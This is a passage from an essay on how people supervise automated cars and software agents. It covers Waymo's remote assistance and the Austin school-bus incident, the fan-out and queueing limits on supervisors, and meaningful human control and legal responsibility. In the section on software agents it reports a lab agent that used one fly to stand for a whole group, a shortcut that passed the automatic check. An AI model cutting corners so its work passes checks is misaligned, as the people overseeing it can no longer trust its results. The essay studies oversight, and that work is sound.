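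Markey's office found that average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and it sees serious risks in that range. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. The senator's concern would be justified for remote driving, but when an agent gives advice, the few seconds the agent needs to look and answer are much longer than the connection delay. No company's letter to the senator gave detailed figures for those seconds, although they affect how long a taxi blocks the road.

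### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals, and the car was the first oncoming vehicle to do so. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

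All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this incident casts doubt on that assurance. The doubt is reasonable, but it applies more to some kinds of advice than to others. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It has no such check on the answer to a question its software could not settle with confidence. Here the lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

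It is unlikely that the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images, two possibilities Markey's office also raises. Waymo employs about half its agents in the Philippines, where they hold local licenses, but this agent worked in Michigan. A delayed image is unlikely because the car was standing still and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

If an agent wrongly answers yes to the question, the car waits longer than necessary, but if they wrongly answer no, it may drive toward a child crossing the road. A designer could therefore require a second agent to confirm a no, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after similar incidents in Austin, and the investigation is still open.

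### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio slightly overstates each agent's load, because some cars are charging or parked at any given moment. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a strongly pro-Waymo commentary. The regulators have since relaxed the rule.

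All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the time agents can spend on the average ride. Its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy agents have a combined 252,000 seconds in an hour, or about 106 seconds per ride. The true figure must be well below that, because agents who were always busy could not respond promptly. Human Progress concludes that these cars aren't remote-controlled, and the arithmetic supports this. It doesn't show that the cars seldom need help, since 106 seconds would be enough for several short questions per ride.

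California's new rules require companies to report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, either on the spot or remotely. Companies don't have to report the requests that a remote assistant resolves, so the public will learn when remote assistance fails but not how much the cars depend on it.

### Fan-out

In human-robot interaction research, fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it when it needs attention.

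Suppose the person has just finished with the first machine. It will not need them again for NT seconds, and in that time they can deal with NT/IT other machines. Adding the first machine gives:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

With a neglect time of 50 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6. The operator spends 10 seconds on each of the six machines and returns to the first a minute after starting, just as its neglect time runs out. If the operator has to steer by hand, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one.

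The formula can give absurd results if interaction time covers only the input. In the Darmstadt simulator, drivers commanded a lane change about once every 67 seconds on the motorway, and entering a command takes about a second. By this calculation, one driver could have driven 67 cars, which is impossible because drivers also had to look at the traffic, decide and watch what the car did.

Even with honest figures, six machines is too many, because machines do not need help on a regular schedule. If the 50 and 10 seconds are only averages and the actual times vary at random, two or three machines will sometimes need attention together. A standard queueing model, with exponentially distributed times, shows how long they wait:

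| Machines | Average wait for attention | Share of time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 s | 47% |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 60% |
| 6 | 14.2 s | 81% |

With six machines, each waits for the operator longer than the operator then spends attending to it, even though the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time. If the average wait must stay below 5 seconds, one operator can handle at most three machines.

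Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested how much such waiting matters in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft. They distinguished three sources of waiting time. The operator needs time to remember what an aircraft was doing, the aircraft may have to queue behind others, and the operator may fail to notice that it needs anything. They added all of these to the interaction time:

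fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example, a total waiting time WT of 5 seconds reduces the fan-out from 6 to 4.3, and 15 seconds reduces it to 3. In their simulation, including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67 percent. Most of the reduction came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed attention. The prediction still fell by 36 percent when the automation was advanced enough that operators only had to handle exceptions.

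The sum somewhat overstates the harm of queues, since an operator is helping one aircraft while another waits. But the test shows that the simple formula is weak because it omits the time a person takes to notice a problem. Waymo avoids much of this delay by having the car send a request, but this misses any problem the car does not detect. An agent who does not follow a car continuously must also work out the situation from scratch each time.

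Under the simple formula, Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent implies a neglect time of 42 times the interaction time. If an agent spends 10 seconds on a request, each car would have to manage on its own for at least seven minutes between requests for the agent to keep up.

### When every car needs help at once

All these calculations assume that the machines run into trouble independently, but one event can affect many of them at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

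The California State Assembly counts 1,593 instances of a Waymo car stopping for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

Too few staff may not be the whole explanation. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty then, as it did two months later, they could have answered 7,000 ten-second questions in about 17 minutes. Either the requests came very close together, or they took much longer than usual to resolve. They might have taken longer partly because some of the cars were blocking one another, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, points out. Telling one car to go achieves nothing if the car in front has to move first, and a system that helps each car separately has no good way to decide the order in which they should move.

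California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds on a dedicated line. That helps a firefighter blocked by a taxi, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests. Waymo's software update does reduce requests, because its vehicles now deal better with dark traffic signals.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, also conclude that preventing requests works better than adding supervisors. They analyzed automated cars merging onto a highway, with remote supervisors who take over the driving when a merge could become dangerous. Supervisors need warning to take over safely, and the analysis allows them 5 to 8 seconds. A car calls a supervisor if both it and a car already on the highway could reach the merging point within that time by accelerating fully. When automated cars on the highway communicate and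 make room for the merging car, far fewer merges require a supervisor. The number of supervisors needed per automated car then falls as such cars become more common.

This is a mathematical analysis of a single maneuver on one-lane roads, and most American operators do not allow remote driving at all. But the general point also applies when people advise vehicles instead of driving them, because a fleet that can work out which vehicle goes first at a dark intersection needs less help from people.

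### Calling a play

An operator can also save attention by giving one command to several machines. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They named their system Playbook after the book of rehearsed moves that a sports team learns. When the captain calls a play by name, the players know their parts and adapt them to what the opponents do.

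In Playbook, each play is a tree of tasks that the operator and the software share. The goal is at the top, and the subtasks and the different ways to do them are below it. An operator with three drones might call a play named "search the harbor" and let the software assign the drones, divide up the area and plan the routes. The operator can also go further down the tree and require that drone 2 take the northern pier, that no drone fly over the ferry terminal, or that one drone follow a route the operator has drawn. The software plans whatever the operator has left open and reports if no plan meets all the conditions.

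The operator decides each time how much to specify. Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off in which specifying more makes the machines more predictable but takes more work. A Playbook user could add details that the Conduct-by-Wire catalogue leaves out, such as how far to move over for a parked van.

In 2005, Parasuraman, Scott Galster and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants commanded up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call automated plays, send individual robots to points on the map, or do both. In the first experiment, the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defense, and participants won more often and faster with the delegation interface. In the second, participants did better when they could combine plays with manual control than with either alone, though they reported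 a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a command could apply to several robots. People did better with the flexible interfaces when they directed four robots, but not when they directed eight. A likely reason is that choosing how much to specify lengthens every interaction, and an operator with eight robots has less time for each one. A fixed set of plays might therefore be the better choice for a large fleet, though these results come from a game with simple robots.

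California's rules for driverless cars include a command much like a play. Emergency officials can send a company a message specifying an area and a duration, and the company must direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid that area. During the blackout, one such command for the worst-affected streets might have been more effective than hundreds of answers to individual cars.

### One machine that herds the others

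A play still requires every machine to interpret its part. Shepherding algorithms need only one capable machine, the herder, which moves a group of simpler ones by approaching them. The members of the group follow a few fixed rules that keep them near their neighbors, prevent collisions, and move them away from the herder. Long and colleagues list possible uses such as cleaning up oil spills and keeping birds away from aircraft.

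The best-known rule for the herder comes from Daniel Strömbom and colleagues, who checked their model against data from real herding in Australia. The herder repeatedly chooses between two actions. To collect, it goes behind the animal farthest from the group's center and pushes it back toward the others. To drive, it goes behind the whole group, on the side away from the target, and pushes the group forward. Clayton and Abbass (2019), in *Machine Teaching in Hierarchical Genetic Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for collecting:

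d > r · N^(2/3)

Here d is the distance of the farthest animal from the center, N is the number of animals and r is the distance at which two animals start to avoid each other. For 27 animals and an r of 2 meters, N^(2/3) is 9 and the limit is 18 meters. If one animal is 20 meters from the center, the herder fetches it. Once every animal is within 18 meters, the herder drives the group.

The limit is generous, and a herder that required a tight group would spend all its time collecting strays. If each of the 27 animals takes up 4 square meters, they fit into a circle with a radius of about 6 meters, and a stray can be three times as far out before the herder turns back for it. With 216 animals, the tightly packed radius is about 17 meters and the limit is 72 meters, more than four times the radius.

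In several simulations, the herder zigzagged behind the group, much as real dogs do, though nobody had programmed it to. Other simulations show the limits of herding. In one that Long and colleagues describe, the sheep fled at a slight angle instead of directly away from the herder, which had trouble guiding them once the typical error reached 8 degrees. In another, the herder could manage a flock whose members moved at different speeds unless the slowest was much slower than the average. Both problems would be common among real robots with worn wheels or poor sensors. In an early experiment with actual robots, the herder had to guide only one other robot and succeeded in 67 percent of trials.

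### Commanding the herder

With the neglect and interaction times in the earlier example, instructing 27 robots one by one would take at least five operators. With a herder, one person gives one command, and the number of robots hardly affects that person's workload. Delay also matters less, because the herder reacts to strays without waiting for the operator.

The command can also be more abstract than those at a sheepdog trial, because Strömbom's herder needs only the position of the pen.

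But the rule covers only two situations, and a person is useful in the rest. Suppose 26 of the robots are within 10 meters of the center and the last one is 25 meters away with a jammed wheel. Because it is beyond the 18-meter limit, the herder goes to collect it. The robot does not move, so the herder stays behind it indefinitely while the other 26 wait. A person who sees the problem can tell the herder to leave that robot out. The other 26 are well within their own limit of about 17.5 meters, so the herder can start driving them immediately.

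A person can also choose the route. The basic rule pushes the group straight toward its target, even if a ditch is in the way. A person might set a series of intermediate targets around the ditch, as a handler takes sheep through one gate after another. Clayton and Abbass (2019) considered herding in the general case unsolved for artificial intelligence, and mentioned earlier work that made it easier by combining the software with human guidance.

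The person could also command collecting and driving separately, which gives more control than setting a target but takes less work than steering the herder by hand. For example, they could order the herder to collect before the group enters a narrow passage. Clayton and Abbass trained a herder that could be used this way, with a separate system of rewards for each action. When learning to collect, the herder gained points for approaching the right position behind a stray and lost twice as many for moving away from it. It was also penalized for disturbing the sheep on the way there. Clayton and Abbass split the task to make learning easier, but doing so also produced two named skills that an operator could call like plays.

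An operator who commands only the herder can't direct any other robot individually. To send one of the 27 to inspect something, the operator would have to make the herder separate it from the rest, and separating one sheep from a flock is among the hardest tests at a sheepdog trial. If the herder breaks down, the operator can't direct the 27 at all, because they respond only to being chased.

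## Whether setting targets amounts to control

A driver who commands a maneuver gives up control of the details, much as an operator who commands a herder does, even though the driver directs only one car. Suppose a driver on a country road comes up behind a cyclist and commands the car to overtake. The lane is 3.25 meters wide, a double line forbids crossing into the other lane, and the left end of the cyclist's handlebar is 80 centimeters from the edge of the road. The car, which is 1.8 meters wide, moves left until it almost touches the line and passes 65 centimeters from the handlebar. The startled cyclist swerves off the road and breaks a wrist.

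The driver decided to overtake, chose the moment and had set the desired speed, but did not choose the 65 centimeters between the car and the cyclist. The Conduct-by-Wire catalogue would have let them adjust the car's position in its lane but not its distance from a cyclist. Possibly nobody chose that distance. An engineer may have given the line priority over the gap a year earlier, with quite different roads in mind.

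So the driver controlled whether the car overtook but not how. It is harder to say whether the driver should answer for the broken wrist. If a taxi passenger asks the driver to overtake and the taxi passes a cyclist too closely, most people would blame the taxi driver. The person behind the wheel of the automated car did little more than that passenger, but nobody else in the car could take the blame.

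### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and engineers discuss such cases in terms of meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which critics feared would kill civilians and leave nobody responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and to know that they may have to answer for it.

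Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, point out that a system can meet both conditions without any human in operational control. They also treat meaningful human control as a matter of degree.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. If the cyclist were a wobbling child and the car still left 65 centimeters, it would not be tracking the reason for giving cyclists room. The car would presumably move further over if there were no double line, so it does track the rule about the line. It also tracks the driver's wish to get past, because the driver would not have given the command without that wish.

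The driver presumably wanted to spare the cyclist as well, but the command did not convey this. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies tracking to cars that people can drive either by hand or with automation. It distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as getting past this cyclist now, from more distant ones, such as arriving home safely. A car can respond well to the close reasons but not to the distant ones. A maneuver command makes this likely because it conveys a close reason but not the distant ones behind it.

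Meaningful control also depends on whose reasons a system tracks. Baum and colleagues discuss the philosopher Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track the reasons that actually favor an action, not just whatever moves its user. On this view, a car that squeezed past because its driver was impatient would be obedient but not under meaningful control. However, Veluwenkamp sees a difficulty with his own position. If a good reason is a reason for everyone, knowing that a car tracks it doesn't tell us who is responsible for the car.

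Tracing is supposed to identify that person, but it does so poorly here. The driver knows they are responsible but probably doesn't know how close the car gets to cyclists. The engineer knows how the software ranks the line and the gap, but has never seen this road and may not expect to answer for what happens there. After passing twenty cyclists in the same car, the driver would know what to expect, and tracing would identify them much more clearly. Learning, one of the five parts of Sheridan's supervisory control, therefore affects the driver's responsibility as well as their skill.

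It is easier to check whether a car tracks human reasons if its software represents them explicitly, as some experimental systems do. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test vision-language models that drive, because it is unclear whether their decisions respond to human reasons.

### What experts want a car to consider

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked what a car should consider when it plans a maneuver, and sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, emissions, local customs and passenger comfort.

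The experts then watched a video much like the cyclist case. In it, a passenger is on the way to an important meeting, and the car catches up with a cyclist traveling at half its speed. The road has a double yellow line and no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert, the group's specialist in law, said that the car should stay behind. Several others thought it should cross the line. They argued that following the cyclist would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and stress the cyclist, who would have a car close behind. Some expected the car to obey the line and its driver to take control and pass the cyclist manually.

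Experts on both sides appealed to safety, some to avoid a risky maneuver and others to prevent the disruption a slow car causes. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety comes first. Efficiency, comfort, interaction with other road users and public acceptance come second, and traffic rules matter as long as they don't conflict with the rest. The car that injured the cyclist reversed this order by following the traffic rule instead of keeping a safe distance.

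This ranking is tentative. The researchers asked what the car would do, and only some experts went on to say what it should do. The experts also discussed whether to overtake much more than how closely to do so. The study has only secondhand accounts of what cyclists think about having a car behind them.

### Feeling in control

Drivers who answer for what a car does should at least know what it is doing and be able to prevent the worst outcomes. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to assess this by combining driving measurements with questionnaires. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

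The simulated car traveled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and had to overtake slower vehicles while others came toward it. Participants could only steer. Each of them drove the 1.4-kilometer route once by hand, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton-meters of torque to the wheel got full control, and the automation started to take control back one second after the driver stopped. On every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as though its sensors had missed the rider.

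With traded control, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later, came closer to a collision and had to use more force. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it, because they timed the first opposing force on the wheel in one mode and the switch of control in the other.

After each automated run, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had enough control or that the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and the driving data, and found one of them. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (a coefficient of −0.34). The car could not adapt to any driver's intentions, because it followed a recorded path. Contrary to another prediction, drivers gave higher ratings for control on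 runs where they reacted later.

Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference. The researchers had told them to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, which seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. A driver who commands an overtaking maneuver will probably feel responsible for the cyclist too, if the manual says they are. But feeling responsible doesn't mean they could have prevented the injury. If the cyclist is traveling at 20 km/h and the driver is only 10 meters behind when they realize the car won't move over any further, they have 1.2 seconds to act.

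George and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel in control when they have little real influence. Their study was small and did not include maneuver commands. Suryana (2026) draws on this research in the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* and concludes that driving data can provide some information about tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behavior alone. That seems right, since tracing depends on what people know and accept.

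### What "overtake" leaves out

The command "overtake" sets a goal but leaves open how much room to give the cyclist, how fast to pass, whether to cross the line, how long to wait for a better stretch of road and when to give up. The driver doesn't add that nobody should get hurt, because another person wouldn't need to be told.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. People routinely delegate discretion to other people. Baum and colleagues note that a human subordinate has learned the standards of the profession and the organization, and that a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. A machine provides no such assurance, so its designers have to supply the missing limits, and the software's other settings will determine any limit they overlook.

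People who steer by hand leave a gap that reflects their own caution, even though they don't choose it in centimeters either, and they can widen it at any moment without having to take over from the car. When a driver commands a maneuver instead, the car's system decides how much room to leave and makes any corrections, unless the driver intervenes.

The most obvious remedy is to set limits in advance, such as a minimum of 1.5 meters when passing a cyclist. On this road, the car would then have to extend 85 centimeters over the double line. It cannot overtake without breaking one of the limits, so the designer also has to decide whether it should cross the line or stay behind. Every new limit can create more such conflicts. Still, cyclists on narrow roads are common enough for engineers to work through these conflicts beforehand, and a fixed limit protects the cyclist even if the driver is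 looking elsewhere.

The car could also ask the driver whether to cross the line or wait. It can follow the cyclist fairly safely until the driver answers, so asking is more practical here than during a lane change on a motorway. But Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval become a burden, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. The car also has to recognize that there is something to ask, and in the cyclist case it had no reason to ask because 65 centimeters was within its limits.

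Approval at chosen points has a similar weakness, since some of Geyer's drivers did not check proposals even though they had to confirm them. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the machine has done or when to stop it. A request that reads only "Overtake now?" repeats the command and leaves out the gap. If the display showed the planned path and the 65 centimeters, the driver could reject the plan, and one who accepted it could hardly say later that they never chose the distance. But they would have to read the display just when they should be watching the cyclist. Fixed limits therefore have to cover most cases, with questions kept for those in which the limits conflict.

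### Software agents that pursue a goal

Leaving limits unstated is riskier with software agents, which use a language model to turn a goal into a plan and then carry it out in email accounts, files and other programs. Baum and colleagues give the example of a professor whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every reply, but if she only reviewed summaries, she could miss the harm until it was done. Over a week, the agent might decline requests from one student after another because the slots were taken. Each refusal would be reasonable, but together they would leave her students without supervision.

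Baum and colleagues apply Sheridan's five functions to this situation. They move most of the supervisor's work to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterward, because the agent acts too often for anyone to watch, which makes monitoring and intervening the hardest functions. Before the agent starts, the professor writes a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterward, she examines what the agent did and revises the agenda.

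They also use this cycle to determine who is accountable when something goes wrong. The third column below extends their scheme to the cyclist.

| Failure | With the email agent | When passing a cyclist | Who answers, for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor never wrote that student meetings matter | Nobody set a minimum gap | The professor |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the system cannot represent it properly | "Leave plenty of room" becomes a position in the lane | The provider |
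| Compliance | The agent has the instruction and declines the meetings anyway | The car has a 1.5-meter limit and breaks it | The provider |
| Inspection | She never looks at the week's refusals | Nobody reviews how closely the cars pass cyclists | The professor, or the provider if the records are unusable |

In this account, answering for something means owing the people affected an explanation. Blame follows only if the explanation fails. The professor owes her students an explanation even if she did everything right, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Several parties can owe a full explanation for the same harm, so the provider's responsibility does not reduce hers.

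This helps with the cyclist, who could reasonably ask the driver why they overtook on that stretch and ask the manufacturer why the car left so little room. But the argument from precautions is weaker for the driver than for the professor. The professor writes the agenda, whereas the manufacturer writes nearly all of the car's, and the driver could not set the gap. The driver's main precaution would have been not to give the command. By this reasoning, it is mainly the manufacturer who should explain why the limit was missing.

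Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no experiment. They concede that a well-kept agenda and regular inspections can give an illusion of control, and that the work may be too much for a person without support. If a high-risk agent cannot meet their requirements, they would rather postpone its use than relax the requirements.

Passi and Singh's observations from a computational biology laboratory show how demanding the inspection can be. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check, and the team noticed the shortcut only when it examined the agent's steps. A car that overtakes cyclists with 65 centimeters of clearance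 would pass a similar check most of the time, since it completes the maneuver and nobody falls.

Reading every step is seldom practical. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The laboratory's scientists also debated how much to tell the agent beforehand. With a short prompt, the agent had to invent the method itself, and it did slightly worse in one small trial. A long prompt cost more to run and could give away the solution, which would mean the scientists had done the difficult part themselves. Drivers face a milder form of this choice, because a command that specified everything would take as much work as steering.

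Passi and Singh conclude that users can't bear this burden alone. They want agent developers to make agents' work easy to trace and constrain, and they want organizations that use agents to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

The division of the supervisor's work and the problem of unstated limits both transfer well from cars to software agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes a principle from research on meaningful human control, that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the outcome, and applies it to coding agents. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a car has a short catalogue of maneuvers whose conditions engineers can test, while an agent makes up its steps as it goes. No instrument can measure whether a week of refusals was fair in the way that sensors measure the distance to a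 cyclist. The professor also sees almost none of the messages, whereas the driver can see the cyclist.

Many of a software agent's actions can wait, such as an email that remains a draft until someone approves it. A car halfway past a cyclist can't pause, so requiring approval makes more sense for an agent's few irreversible actions, such as deleting files, than for a maneuver in traffic.

### Who is responsible in law

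Under UN Regulation No 171, as published on EUR-Lex, a supervising driver remains responsible even for maneuvers that the system initiates, though the manufacturer must design these to follow national traffic rules. The driver who commanded the overtaking maneuver is therefore responsible for the 65 centimeters, and would also have been responsible if the car had crossed the double line.

Drivers remain just as responsible when they make fewer decisions. According to a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, later amendments let the car start a lane change without the driver's confirmation after a warning of at least three seconds, as long as the driver can reject or override it. In the European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that the driver remains "100% legally responsible"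 while the car does more of the driving.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the police and the cyclist know whom to approach first. However, the regulation governs vehicle approval, and national law still determines fines and compensation. The arrangement may also fail the tracing condition, because it puts responsibility on someone who may not know what the car will do. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Manufacturers could help by telling drivers how closely the car passes cyclists and letting them increase the distance.

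When a software agent is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article does not address who compensates people the agent harms.

The UN regulation covers drivers, not remote workers. California's distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants determines whose work counts as driving, but not, by itself, who is liable after a crash. The Waymo agent in Austin who failed to recognize an active school bus made a factual mistake and can fairly be held responsible for that. But Waymo designed the system in which one wrong answer was apparently enough to send the car past the bus, and it knew far more than the agent about what the car would do with the answer.
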